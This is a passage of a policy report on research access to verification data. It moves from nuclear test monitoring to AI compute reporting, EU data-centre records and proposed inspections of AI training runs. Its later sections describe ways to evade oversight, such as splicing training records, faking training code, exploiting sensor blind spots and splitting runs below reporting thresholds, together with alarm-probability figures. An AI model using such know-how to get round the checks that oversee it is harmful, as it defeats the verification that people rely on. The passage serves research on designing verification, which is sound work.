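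Data from some IMS stations is also open. According to *The Hydroacoustic Network of the CTBT International Monitoring System*, since 2014 anyone has been able to download hydroacoustic data from the stations on Australian, British and American territory. These stations include four groups of underwater microphones. The article also identifies open seismic stations that can serve as limited substitutes for closed IMS ones. The Lisbon biologist could therefore start with the open recordings and apply for a contract only if she still needed data from the French station.

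### Has access harmed verification?

There is no publicly known case of a researcher leaking IMS data, or of a state using civilian research based on the data to evade detection. This is fairly weak evidence that sharing the data is safe, because there are only 60 users and a state that had evaded the network would not disclose it.

A stronger reason to expect little harm is that potential violators already have the data. Any signatory planning a secret test can look up what every station recorded last week and calculate how small the explosion would have to be to escape detection. The CTBTO says publicly that the network can detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. Researchers also write openly about evasion. Kitov describes how a state could muffle an explosion of about 1,000 tonnes by setting it off in an underground cavity about 20 metres in radius, ideally in salt.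 But the United States and the Soviet Union both tested this technique decades ago, so a nuclear-armed government would learn very little from his paper.

The remaining danger is that verdicts will be disputed, as one was in 2026. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that on 6 February Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of using cavities to conceal its testing. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. CTBTO responded the same day that its stations had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test (JIIA, *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, 2026).

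On 17 February another US official, Christopher Yeaw, said the alleged test occurred at 9:18 UTC and had a magnitude of 2.75. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). The CTBTO then disclosed that its network had recorded two very small seismic events at that time, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and the CTBTO could not confidently assess their cause from these data alone.

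At least three groups outside CTBTO have looked at the evidence:

- NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found strong compressional waves, which would fit an explosion. But it had a clear signal from only one station, and a natural earthquake can look the same from a single place. It could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.
- The think tank CSIS searched public databases for its *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*. As CSIS reports, it found no seismic event at the site that day, only a magnitude 4.1 earthquake about 200 kilometres away.
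- Kitov reprocessed three days of IMS data from the region, using 76 earlier events as templates. His software proposed 30 events where the official bulletin had one. He thought most of the 30 were mining blasts or other industrial activity, and no analyst had reviewed them. He was unsure which time zone the allegation referred to, and he did not say whether any of the 30 matched the two small signals.

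The one event in the official bulletin was almost certainly the earthquake that CSIS found in the US Geological Survey's records. The bulletin puts it at 10:38 UTC and the Survey at 6:38 p.m. local time, which is the same minute if "local" means Beijing time. The public records therefore agreed with the closed network on an event of about magnitude 4, but CSIS could not find the two much smaller signals that mattered. NORSAR runs Norway's national data centre and has access to IMS data, which a think tank does not have.

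This dispute arose from a government's accusation, not from opening the data to scientists, and the signals were too weak for anyone to settle it. Outside analysis made it harder for either side to claim certainty, since NORSAR neither endorsed Yeaw's confident reading nor cleared China. The treaty allows on-site inspections that could help resolve such a case, but only after it enters into force.

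Confidence in CTBTO might have suffered more if it had had to decide whether China was guilty. A researcher who disagreed would have been contradicting an official verdict, and CTBTO would have had a reason to restrict access. Because it doesn't make that decision, CTBTO can admit that it doesn't know.

### Which conditions AI compute data meet

Sharing became possible largely because seismometers record ground motion, which may reveal a mining blast but rarely anything commercially sensitive about the mine. States also benefit, since the stations that detect nuclear tests help provide tsunami warnings. Among other differences, AI compute data are more likely to reveal commercially sensitive information, and sharing them brings no similar benefit to those who provide them.

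| | Nuclear test monitoring | AI compute data |
|---|---|---|
| What the data describe | The ground, the oceans and the air | A company's chips, training dates and use of capacity |
| Civilian value | Tsunami warnings, research on earthquakes, whales and meteors | Some for electricity use, little for training totals |
| Who already sees them | Every signatory, including suspects | The company and usually one overseer |
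| How outsiders can check them | Open seismic networks | Rough estimates, for instance from a site's power use |
| Who gives the verdict | Each state for itself | Usually the overseer that holds the data |

Electricity records come closest to meeting the first two conditions. A meter outside a data centre measures something physical, and grid planners need the figures whether or not anyone is training a model. But even a power reading can be commercially sensitive when only one company occupies the site. A competitor could learn far more from Company A's fictitious report.

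The difference in who already sees the data matters most for evasion. A developer doesn't normally know what an overseer can infer from its power use, so it could learn something new from a paper on the overseer's blind spots. Publication would be less risky if governments agreed to share monitoring data equally among themselves, but most suspects would still be companies outside the agreement. Nuclear safeguards, in which inspectors visit a state's own facilities under confidentiality rules, are a closer model than test monitoring for proposed inspections inside data centres.

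AI compute data fully meet one condition, which is that the overseer needs better methods and outsiders could develop them. An inspector who can count Company A's chips still has to estimate how much of their capacity the company used. Researchers could work on that estimate without access to any company's records. Universities and national laboratories could run training jobs of known size on their own AI computers, record the power use, and publish both. The published data would serve the same purpose as seismic templates from old test sites and have the same weakness, since a method that works on a university's machines may fail on a commercial site that is ten times larger and uses different chips. An overseer would have to test the method on confidential data before relying on it, as CTBTO did with NET-VISA.

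## What governments collect on training compute and data centres

An overseer needs records to test such methods, and few governments hold any. The United States began collecting compute reports in 2024 and dropped the requirement a year later. The European Union collects records on AI models and on data centres, but gives researchers almost no detail from either set. Outsiders therefore estimate compute from satellite images, permits and company statements. These estimates can be so far off that it is unclear which laws apply to a model.

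### The US reporting duty of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require companies developing the most capable models to report their training plans, security, and safety tests. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. On 26 January 2024, the department sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as likely developers.

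In September 2024 it proposed to make the reports quarterly, in a draft rule published in the Federal Register (2024). Either of two activities would have triggered a report:

- a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations
- acquiring a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations a second, joined by a network faster than 300 gigabits a second

Company A's fictitious run would have fallen below both thresholds. Its 10,000 chips can together perform 10¹⁹ operations a second, a tenth of the cluster threshold. A company running 100,000 such chips at 40% of capacity would pass 10²⁶ operations in 29 days.

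A company above either threshold would have emailed the department each quarter about its plans for the next six months. The department would then have sent questions for the company to answer within 30 days. The questions had to cover training activities, the security of the model's weights and the results of safety tests, but not the number of operations used in training. Unless the department chose to ask for that number, it would have learned only that a run exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

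The draft set rules for counting operations. Companies had to count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations and ignore sparsity, a shortcut that lets a chip skip zeros and lets its maker advertise a higher speed. Without such rules, two companies' totals for identical training runs could differ by a factor of two or more, which would mislead researchers comparing them.

Researchers would not have seen the answers in any case, because the Defense Production Act, which authorised the survey, prohibits disclosure unless the President determines that withholding the information is contrary to the national defence. The department expected the rule to affect between zero and 15 companies, so published totals would have had the same problem as California's small tables.

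President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), before the department had finalised the rule. The department presumably still has the survey answers. The revocation did not end their confidentiality, which comes from the Defense Production Act rather than the order.

### What the United States asks for now

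Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 asks developers to let the government examine new models for 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary. The order covers models based on a classified test of their hacking ability, rather than on their training compute, so a company could take part without disclosing how much compute it used. The Congressional Research Service warns that major developers may decline, and that storing sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. The Service also describes a bill and a discussion draft in Congress on model testing, but does not mention a new compute report.

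California uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which developers its law covers, but neither California's nor New York's incident form has a field for how much compute a developer used.

Other proposals would collect data on where chips are. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips sold abroad to have a way to verify their location. Exporters would have to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. This would help the department find smuggled chips, but a chip's location does not show what anyone trained on it. The bill also would not cover chips that stay in the United States.

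### Reports from cloud providers

Many developers rent their chips, so the cloud provider has its own record of how many chips a customer used and when. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government use these records. The proposal is modelled on banking rules, which require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious ones.

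The government and the industry would first agree on a compute threshold high enough to exclude ordinary customers, and revise it as the technology changed. Providers would verify the identity of any customer above the threshold, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government. A provider could also suspend a customer's access at any time, which a chip seller cannot do after delivery.

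The Commerce Department proposed a narrower rule in January 2024. It would have required US cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report those training large models that could assist cyberattacks. The department had not finalised this rule either when Biden left office.

A provider's record is useful because the developer did not write it. If Company A reported using 10,000 chips for 90 days but its provider had billed it for 20,000, an overseer would have reason to ask questions. However, a customer could divide a run between providers to stay below the reporting level at each. Companies that own their data centres, including some of the largest developers, have no outside provider. Egan and Heim designed the scheme to inform governments, so researchers would need separate permission to read the reports.

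### The EU's notice for models above 10²⁵ operations

The EU AI Act requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model's training passes 10²⁵ operations, or after the company learns that it will. Company A's run would pass that threshold on 29 March, about four weeks after it began. But the company would know this when it planned the run, so its notice might be due before training started.

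The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines let a company calculate a model's total training compute either from the hardware it used or from the model's design and the amount of training data. They ask for an estimate accurate to within 30%. The AI Act also requires developers to document training compute, training time and energy use, and to give these documents to the AI Office on request.

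Very little of this information becomes public. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the Act doesn't require the list to state how much compute each model used. The Commission can also designate a model for other reasons, so a listed model may not have passed 10²⁵. The Act's confidentiality rules cover the rest of the information.

### What each figure in a compute report reveals

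Company A's total of 3.1 × 10²⁵ is the number of chips multiplied by their speed, the average share of capacity used and the running time. The share of capacity used, given as 40%, is the hardest to check. At 30% the total would be 2.3 × 10²⁵, and at 50% it would be 3.9 × 10²⁵. To get below the EU's threshold, the company would have to claim less than 13%, which an inspector would probably find suspicious.

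A competitor would learn something different from each figure.

| Figure | What a competitor could learn |
|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | How much Company A can spend; at $30,000 a chip, the hardware cost $300 million |
| 10¹⁵ operations a second | Which generation of chips it has managed to buy |
| 40% of capacity | How good its engineers are; a competitor at 30% needs a third more chip time for the same work |
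| 1 March to 29 May | When to expect the next model |
| 3.1 × 10²⁵ in total | Roughly how large the training effort was, but not how the company carried it out |

The total is the least revealing entry because many combinations of inputs could produce it. For example, 30,000 chips running for 30 days would give the same total. An overseer needs all the inputs to detect a false total, but it could publish the total a year later with little harm to the company.

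Companies sometimes publish these figures. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models reported that training the largest took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on up to 16,000 chips, running at 38–43% of capacity. Meta gave the model away, so it had less reason to hide how it was made. A developer that sells access to its models may be less willing to disclose the same information.

Power data vary in the same way. Suppose Company A's site draws 14 megawatts during those 90 days (1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling) and 5 megawatts for the rest of the year. It uses about 63 gigawatt-hours over the year. A site drawing a steady 7.2 megawatts would report the same annual total, so a competitor could not tell from that total whether a large training run had taken place.

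Daily readings would show power jumping on 1 March and falling after 29 May. The competitor could divide 14 megawatts by 1.4 kilowatts per chip to estimate that the run used 10,000 chips. A three-day dip in April would suggest that the run had broken down. Researchers who want to detect undeclared training need readings at least this detailed, and the yearly total would be almost useless to them.

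### What the EU's data-centre database contains

The EU already collects yearly figures of this kind for environmental purposes. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), operators must report every year on each data centre whose computing equipment has an installed power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. Company A's rented site in Sweden would qualify easily, and its owner would submit:

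- the site's name, owner, operator, municipality and opening date
- its installed computing power in kilowatts, and its floor area
- its energy use for the year, both in total and for computing equipment alone
- its use of water, renewable energy and waste heat
- its server and storage capacity, and the data traffic in and out

None of these entries records a training run, a customer or the number of AI chips. The measure of server capacity relies on a benchmark for conventional servers and is probably a poor guide to AI chips. An overseer could still use the energy figures to check a company's claims. If a company reported a training run that needed 30 gigawatt-hours, and the site reported using only 20 all year, at least one of the reports would be wrong. The Commission would hold both reports, although in different departments. But the check works only if the company trained the model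 in the EU and named the right site, and many of the largest developers train elsewhere.

The public can see how many data centres reported in each country and across the EU, along with their combined power demand, energy use and water use. It can also see average efficiency by type and size of data centre. A country's average for a category appears only if at least three data centres contributed to it. California might use a similar rule.

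The regulation does not apply this minimum number of contributors to national totals. If only one data centre in a small country reported, the published total would be that site's electricity use. The averages also give more weight to sites that use more energy, so the average for a category with one huge data centre and two small ones would mostly reflect the huge one, even if the category met the minimum.

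The Commission can read every entry, and each country can read those from its own territory. Both must keep data on individual sites confidential. The regulation classes such data as affecting the operators' commercial interests, which is one of the grounds for refusing a request under the EU's document-access law. The Belgian group would therefore find these data even harder to obtain than incident reports, because the Commission would have to argue that the incident reports are sensitive.

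Researchers have no separate route to the data. EU statistical law can give scientists confidential access to individual records, but this regulation provides only aggregated data for European statistics. Researchers can look for figures that operators publish themselves. The underlying energy directive requires countries to make operators publish them, with an exception for trade secrets.

### The dispute over secrecy

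The confidentiality clause was not in the Commission's first draft, circulated in December 2023. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, traced it to Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. Both had suggested the same article in early 2024, and the Commission adopted it almost word for word. The Commission replied that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. The draft did promise publication only "in aggregated form", but that would not have ruled out individual requests.

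Ten legal scholars told the journalists that the clause could break EU transparency rules, particularly the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam argued that officials should decide case by case what deserves protection. Her approach would suit research well, because releasing an old yearly total carries very different risks from releasing a site's current expansion plans.

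Sources close to the matter say the Commission believes internally that operators might stop reporting if it published data on each site. Companies raise the same concern about incident reports, and data-centre reporting is one of the few cases with some figures. Under full confidentiality, only 36% of eligible data centres, about 770 sites, had reported by April 2026, and the Commission considered only 80% of the data accurate and reliable. The Uptime Institute, a data-centre consultancy, found that many operators had left out some or all of the required data because they considered it confidential business information.

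Confidentiality was not enough to get most operators to report. The Commission may still be right, because even fewer might have reported without confidentiality. Weak enforcement could also explain much of the gap, since operators had a legal duty to report.

In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament called the secrecy clause "unlawful" and asked the Commission to drop it (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*). In the Parliament's industry committee on 10 November, the Spanish member Nicolás González Casares asked for each site's consumption (Miljö & Utveckling, *EU-parlamentariker ifrågasätter datacentersekretess*).

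In September 2026 the Commission adopted rules for public labels that grade each data centre from A to G on energy and water efficiency, subject to objection by the Parliament or member states within two months. The first labels are due by 15 August 2027. National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026) explains that the labels would also show where a site's energy comes from and whether it can help balance the grid. But the site's total electricity use would remain confidential, according to InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026).

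The energy grade depends on the site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A site that uses 60 gigawatt-hours, 50 of them for computing, scores 1.2, and so does a site that uses 600 gigawatt-hours, 500 of them for computing. The label can therefore help a customer choose an efficient data centre, but a researcher can't use it to estimate how much computing happens there.

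The labels may provide better evidence on whether publicity deters reporting. Researchers could compare the share of data centres that report before and after August 2027. A fall would give some support to the Commission's worry, though a rise might only mean that countries had begun to enforce the reporting duty. The Commission must review the scheme later, and Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) notes that the Commission may then consider auditing some of the reported data.

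### Energy statistics in the United States

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) surveys commercial buildings every few years and publishes de-identified records, but too few of these cover large data centres to support research on AI. US law allows statistical agencies to give approved researchers confidential access to data, and a single application process covers EIA and other federal agencies. EIA does not appear to offer records on individual data centres through this process. If it collected them, researchers would already have a procedure for requesting access, whereas the EU database has none. The records would probably be yearly or monthly, making them more useful for studying electricity demand than for detecting a particular training run.

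### What outsiders can estimate for themselves

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, estimates figures that companies and governments do not publish. For data centres, it studies satellite images, building and generator permits, and company announcements. Cooling equipment is one of the best clues, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Analysts can identify the cooling units on or beside a building, estimate how much heat they could remove, and infer how much power the site could use. Permits for backup generators provide a second estimate.

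These methods measure how much computing a site could do. A satellite image cannot show whether the chips are training a model, running one for customers or sitting idle until software is ready. A company may also announce chips long before it installs them.

For individual models, Epoch AI uses the same formula as in Company A's case when it knows the chips and the training time, or calculates from the size of the model and its training data. It labels its estimates by confidence. For those it calls "confident", the stated error is a factor of about three in either direction. This rises to ten for "likely" estimates and about thirty for "speculative" ones. Applied to Company A's true total of 3.1 × 10²⁵, these margins have very different consequences:

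| Label | Range around 3.1 × 10²⁵ | What an outsider could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 1.0 × 10²⁵ to 9.3 × 10²⁵ | Probably above the EU threshold and below California's |
| Likely | 3.1 × 10²⁴ to 3.1 × 10²⁶ | Either threshold could fall inside the range |
| Speculative | 1.0 × 10²⁴ to 9.3 × 10²⁶ | Very little about which laws apply |

Estimates this rough are good enough to track the growth of compute, which increases severalfold each year, but not to determine whether a particular company should have notified the Commission. Official data would show how much of the chips' capacity the company used and how long training took, the two things outsiders most often have to guess. It would also cover failed and unreleased runs, which leave few public traces.

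An overseer could check the reliability of outside estimates without releasing any company's figures. The AI Office, for example, could compare Epoch AI's published estimates for 12 models with the compute totals in its own files and announce, say, that nine were within a factor of two. Researchers would then know how far to trust the method for models that nobody has reported. The office could also investigate any large discrepancy, which could mean that Epoch AI had misjudged a data centre or that a company had filed a false total.

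## Proposed inspections of AI training under an international agreement

No international agreement lets inspectors check how anyone trains AI models. Such inspections exist only as proposals, as does any access for researchers to what inspectors might collect. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on advanced AI, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They also plan a channel for warning each other of dangerous incidents, but experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* do not expect the two governments to discuss comprehensive AI governance. In November President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He and President Xi agreed to keep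 humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no inspections.

### What inspectors would collect

If two rival countries agreed to cap the size of training runs, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) would have inspectors begin by counting chips. They would visit data centres, record the chips there and install cameras so that nobody could move chips out unnoticed. Each data centre would then keep a register of what its chips did, and inspectors would check it for inconsistencies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, adds network taps, which copy a sample of the data passing between chips, and power sensors.

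Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, would have companies list all the hardware in a data centre, down to memory and cooling, and submit the list privately to a central authority. She rates the idea as hardly feasible for now because no such authority exists.

| Record | What it could show | What is sensitive | Who would see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | How many chips there are, and where | Spending, suppliers, total capacity | Inspectors or a central authority |
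| Site visits and cameras | That nobody has moved the chips or built a hidden room for more | Building layout, physical security, other customers' equipment | Inspectors, with company staff beside them |
| Power readings | How hard the chips worked, and when | Training dates, breakdowns, efficiency | Inspectors, reading the logs on site under supervision |
| Network samples | Whether traffic fits the declared work | Pieces of the model, training data, users' prompts | Ideally only computers that both sides trust |
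| Samples of the work | Whether the declared training really took place | Model weights, code, training data | Only computers in a sealed facility |

Site visits are the closest to being ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as usable now, though they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Network taps are much further off. According to Baker and colleagues, taps could capture all the traffic between chips only if manufacturers redesigned the hardware around them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes the simpler option of placing the tap where a data centre's clusters connect to the outside world, but offers only a schematic design.

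Inspections work only at sites the inspectors know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and argues that the search for hidden chips would fail first if the cap were lowered. Satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 leading chips, but may miss smaller ones. They would find Company A's 14-megawatt site, but might miss the same capacity split equally among three sites. Using public data, Epoch AI has located 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips and traced 15.7 million chips to an owner.

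### Making the chip time add up

At known sites, inspectors would compare how long the chips ran with how long the declared work should have taken. Company A's 10,000 chips ran for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours. Its declared training run would account for all of those hours if the chips ran at 40% of capacity.

A company could understate that percentage to hide a second run, so one method that Baker and colleagues describe is to assume that the company uses its chips efficiently. If the inspectors assume 50%, the declared run needs only 17.3 million chip-hours. The remaining 4.3 million chip-hours would look as if Company A had secretly used 2,000 chips for the whole three months, even though it has been honest.

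Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the achievable efficiency more carefully, or giving the company technical help to reach it. Another option is to compare the site's pattern of power use with the pattern the declared work should produce.

### Re-running a sample in a sealed facility

Inspectors could also repeat part of the training to see whether they get the same result. The company's files would have to stay secret while they did so. The procedure might go as follows:

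1. During training, the company regularly saves a snapshot of the model, along with the code and data it used since the last one. It gives the inspectors a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. After training, the inspectors choose some pairs of neighbouring snapshots at random.
3. The company brings those files to a small computing cluster. The inspectors supply, guard and operate the chips. The company controls the room around them, searches people on their way out and limits how much data may leave.
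4. The cluster checks the files against the hashes, loads the first snapshot of each pair, repeats the training and compares the result with the second. Chips round numbers in slightly different ways, so the test has to allow a small mismatch.
5. The cluster reports whether the samples matched. Nothing else leaves the room.

If 5% of the segments were false, a random sample of 50 would include at least one false segment 92% of the time. But a company can cheat with far fewer false segments. In a "glue-ing" attack, it joins the records of two different training runs and presents them as one, so only the segment at the join is false. In a run of 1,000 segments, a random sample of 50 would include that segment 5% of the time.

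The inspectors would therefore also run tests that need little computation on every segment, such as looking for a sudden jump in the model's weights. They would have to examine the code too, because a program could appear to train a model while copying in weights the company had prepared earlier. Baker and colleagues offer a plausible defense against each attack they identified, but acknowledge that researchers have done few experiments and that new attacks may appear.

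Engineers also still have to develop the sealed cluster. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, a participant in a workshop of about 40 people, writing as nacicankaya, reports growing interest in small demonstrations with off-the-shelf parts but calls the field "still tiny".

### Proving a total without revealing its parts

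A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Suppose a company trained a model at three sites and wants to prove that the training took a total of 31 units of 10²⁴ operations each, without disclosing any site's share. The company and the verifier use two public numbers, g and h, in a form of arithmetic where multiplying is easy but working out an exponent is practically impossible. The numbers must be chosen so that nobody knows how g and h are related.

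1. For each site, the company takes the site's figure m and a random number r, and publishes the seal C = gᵐhʳ. The random number hides m, and the company cannot later claim a different figure.
2. The inspector multiplies the three seals. Exponents add up, so the product is gᴹhᴿ, where M is the total work and R the sum of the random numbers. The inspector divides this by g³¹ and calls the result Y. If M is 31, the g disappears and Y = hᴿ.
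3. The company now has to show that it knows R. It picks a new random number k and sends T = hᵏ.
4. The inspector replies with a random number e.
5. The company returns s = k + eR.
6. The inspector checks that hˢ = T × Yᵉ.

A company with a different total could pass only by guessing e in advance. Since k disguises R, the answers reveal nothing about the separate sites. The company would also need to prove that none of its figures was negative. Otherwise it could offset ten secret units at one site with a figure of minus ten at another.

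Cryptographers understand this kind of proof well, but it shows only that the sealed figures add up to 31, not that the company entered true figures. To prevent false entries, a tamper-proof chip or meter would have to seal the figures itself, and current chips are probably not secure enough. Baker and colleagues note that individual researchers with small budgets have defeated leading manufacturers' security features. They estimate that replacing four million insecure AI chips would cost about $120 billion.

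A company could in principle prove every step of the training in this way, not just the total. Producing such a proof takes far more computing than the training itself, so it has been practical only for small models. Scher and Thiergart use "zero-knowledge" more loosely, for any check that leaks nothing sensitive. One of their examples is a protected processor beside each AI chip that compares the chip's memory with the declared work. In 2024, they thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years, but the great majority of verification methods needed years of research.

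### Why a verdict gives scientists little to study

Both techniques are meant to produce a yes or no answer, and an inspector needs little more. But techniques that protect the company better leave less data for anyone to analyse. If a sealed facility performed 200 checks in a year and 198 passed, a scientist who saw only those results could not tell whether the two failures came from cheating, a faulty chip or a tolerance that was too strict. The scientist also could not tell how many of the 198 passes missed cheating.

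Baker and colleagues describe options between giving inspectors only a verdict and giving them full access. Inspectors might receive a fixed amount of extra information, such as which part of a declaration deserves a closer look. Human auditors could adapt their tests as they went along, or AI auditors could do so and then have their memories wiped. These options are meant for inspections, but research could use the same limit on output. A scientist could submit a program, have the sealed cluster run it on the sampled files, and receive a short table of how large the mismatches were on each type of chip. This would resemble sending a query to a data holder, except that the company would not run the query itself.

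Such research is possible only if the data is kept. To protect confidentiality, however, Baker and colleagues suggest storing some data for only a few days when inspectors find no discrepancy. They also raise the possibility of storing programs securely until detection methods improve, which might deter companies from cheating now. Scientists could then test new methods on these old cases.

### What nuclear inspectors keep secret

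The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has faced a similar problem for decades in checking that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Each facility sends it a list of the type, quantity, form and location of its material, and the IAEA compares the list with its own measurements and with public information. Krawec explains that countries' declarations are confidential. Safeguards agreements also require the agency to protect commercial and industrial secrets that its inspectors learn on site.

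The IAEA publishes its overall conclusions every year, with totals for inspections and for material under safeguards. It also publishes a good deal about its methods, even though a government planning to divert nuclear material can read it too. For example, it gives 8 kilograms as the quantity of plutonium that matters for a weapon, and it publishes target values for how accurately laboratories and instruments should measure nuclear material.

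Outside experts help the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) improve its nuclear inspection methods without reading its files on individual countries. National laboratories develop instruments through programmes that member countries fund, and can test them on material whose composition they already know. Other laboratories analyse dust that inspectors have wiped from surfaces at nuclear sites. The samples arrive under code numbers, so the laboratories are not told which country they came from. In 2017 the IAEA invited teams to build robots that could carry its instruments around nuclear facilities, which the teams could do without knowing what inspectors had found there.

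An AI inspectorate could copy most of this, although code numbers would protect AI companies less well because there are so few companies. In the nuclear system, independent researchers can show that an instrument is inaccurate, but they cannot check whether the IAEA reached the right conclusion about a particular country, because the file is confidential.

Public information can fill a little of that gap. The IAEA has an internal database that gathers news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts remove irrelevant items. Krawec proposes a public version for AI, which independent researchers could build without permission from a government or company. She considers it one of the most feasible ideas in her study.

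### How often inspectors would miss a violation

No measurement of a training run will be exact, so inspectors have to decide how far above the cap a reading must be before they raise an alarm. Suppose their measurement error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10% of the cap, and they set the alarm at 20% above the cap. A run that exceeds the cap by 10% will then set off the alarm only if the reading is at least one standard deviation too high, which happens about 16% of the time.

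For a run whose true size is x times the cap, the chance of an alarm is

P = 1 − Φ((1.2 − x) / 0.1),

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. The table adds two other arrangements.

| True size of the run | Error 10%, alarm at 20% above | Error 10%, alarm at 10% above | Error 5%, alarm at 10% above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly at the cap | 2% | 16% | 2% |
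| 10% above | 16% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% above | 50% | 84% | 98% |
| 30% above | 84% | 98% | over 99% |

Lowering the alarm threshold catches more violations, but it also flags one in six honest companies that train right up to the cap. Halving the measurement error catches at least as many violations without the extra false alarms. This requires research, and researchers can't tell whether they have reduced the error unless they know how large it was to begin with.

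A violator could also use the published figures to plan a run 10% above the cap, with a five-in-six chance of escaping detection. But it would gain only 10% more computing, and over four such runs the chance of at least one alarm would rise to about 50% if the errors were independent. A government that had signed the agreement would probably know the figures anyway, because both sides would negotiate the alarm level and inspect the sensors. Publishing the overall error rate therefore seems to help scientists more than violators.

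A specific blind spot is far more dangerous. Suppose a scientist finds a way of running the chips that makes the sensors read 15% too low. A company that used it for a training run 30% above the cap would cut the chance of an alarm from 84% to 17%. Inspectors would need to fix the flaw before anyone published it. That could take a long time if the flaw were in a chip's hardware, which manufacturers usually cannot repair after making it.

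In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) proposes testing such doubts without publishing "an evasion manual". Some of the work would be public, but a panel that had security clearance or that both sides trusted would do the sensitive tests, keep the methods secret and release its conclusions with a range of uncertainty. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest opening some details of a test to public scrutiny and keeping others secret, so that a cheater would have to worry about both.

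Keeping error rates secret also makes an agreement harder to defend politically. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Daley writes that both numbers came from judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not from seismology. He expects the same argument over AI, with opponents presenting every imaginable evasion as proof that an agreement cannot work. Publishing an error rate would make exaggerated claims easier to challenge, though it would not settle how much risk is acceptable.

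### What an AI inspectorate could share

The proposals are mainly for governments and focus much more on protecting data than on research, but several of their ideas would still help scientists. The possible further steps in the table go beyond these proposals.

| What to share | What authors propose | Possible further step | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Open-source sensor designs and outside attempts to defeat them (Baker and colleagues) | Publish failed tests once inspectors have fixed the fault | Some faults may be impossible to fix |
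| Test data | Small demonstrations with off-the-shelf parts (nacicankaya) | Release the readings, including those from deliberate cheating | A method may fail on a much larger cluster |
| Totals | Voluntary public summaries of computing use (Krawec) | Have the inspectorate publish a yearly total after a delay | Patterns over several years |
| Error rates | Conclusions and uncertainty ranges from expert tests (Daley) | Publish the number of checks, alarms and confirmed violations | A single alarm may identify a company |

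Test data are the safest to release because they need not involve any company. A university could record training jobs on its own cluster and include some with spliced records or padded code. Scientists elsewhere could then compete to find the falsified ones.

Delayed totals still carry risks. A year's delay would hide the launch date of the next model, but Daley warns that even a series of aggregate reports may reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments. Governments also have to consider what a future AI system could infer from figures that look harmless now. A single total for all countries in the agreement would be safer than a total for each, especially where two or three companies do most of the training.

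Because detection is imperfect, the inspectorate would have to distinguish alarms from confirmed violations. Suppose 100 compliant runs are exactly at the cap and two others exceed it by 20%. With the first arrangement in the detection table, inspectors should expect about two false alarms and one real one. If they published the names of companies with unresolved alarms, most of the companies named would have complied with the cap.

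Sharing the inspection methods would also let scientists from rival countries test them. According to nacicankaya, people working on treaty verification for AI are "essentially nonexistent" in mainland China. The Chinese government would have little reason to trust a sensor that only American and European scientists had tried to defeat. Readings from a university cluster would be an easy starting point for Chinese scientists.
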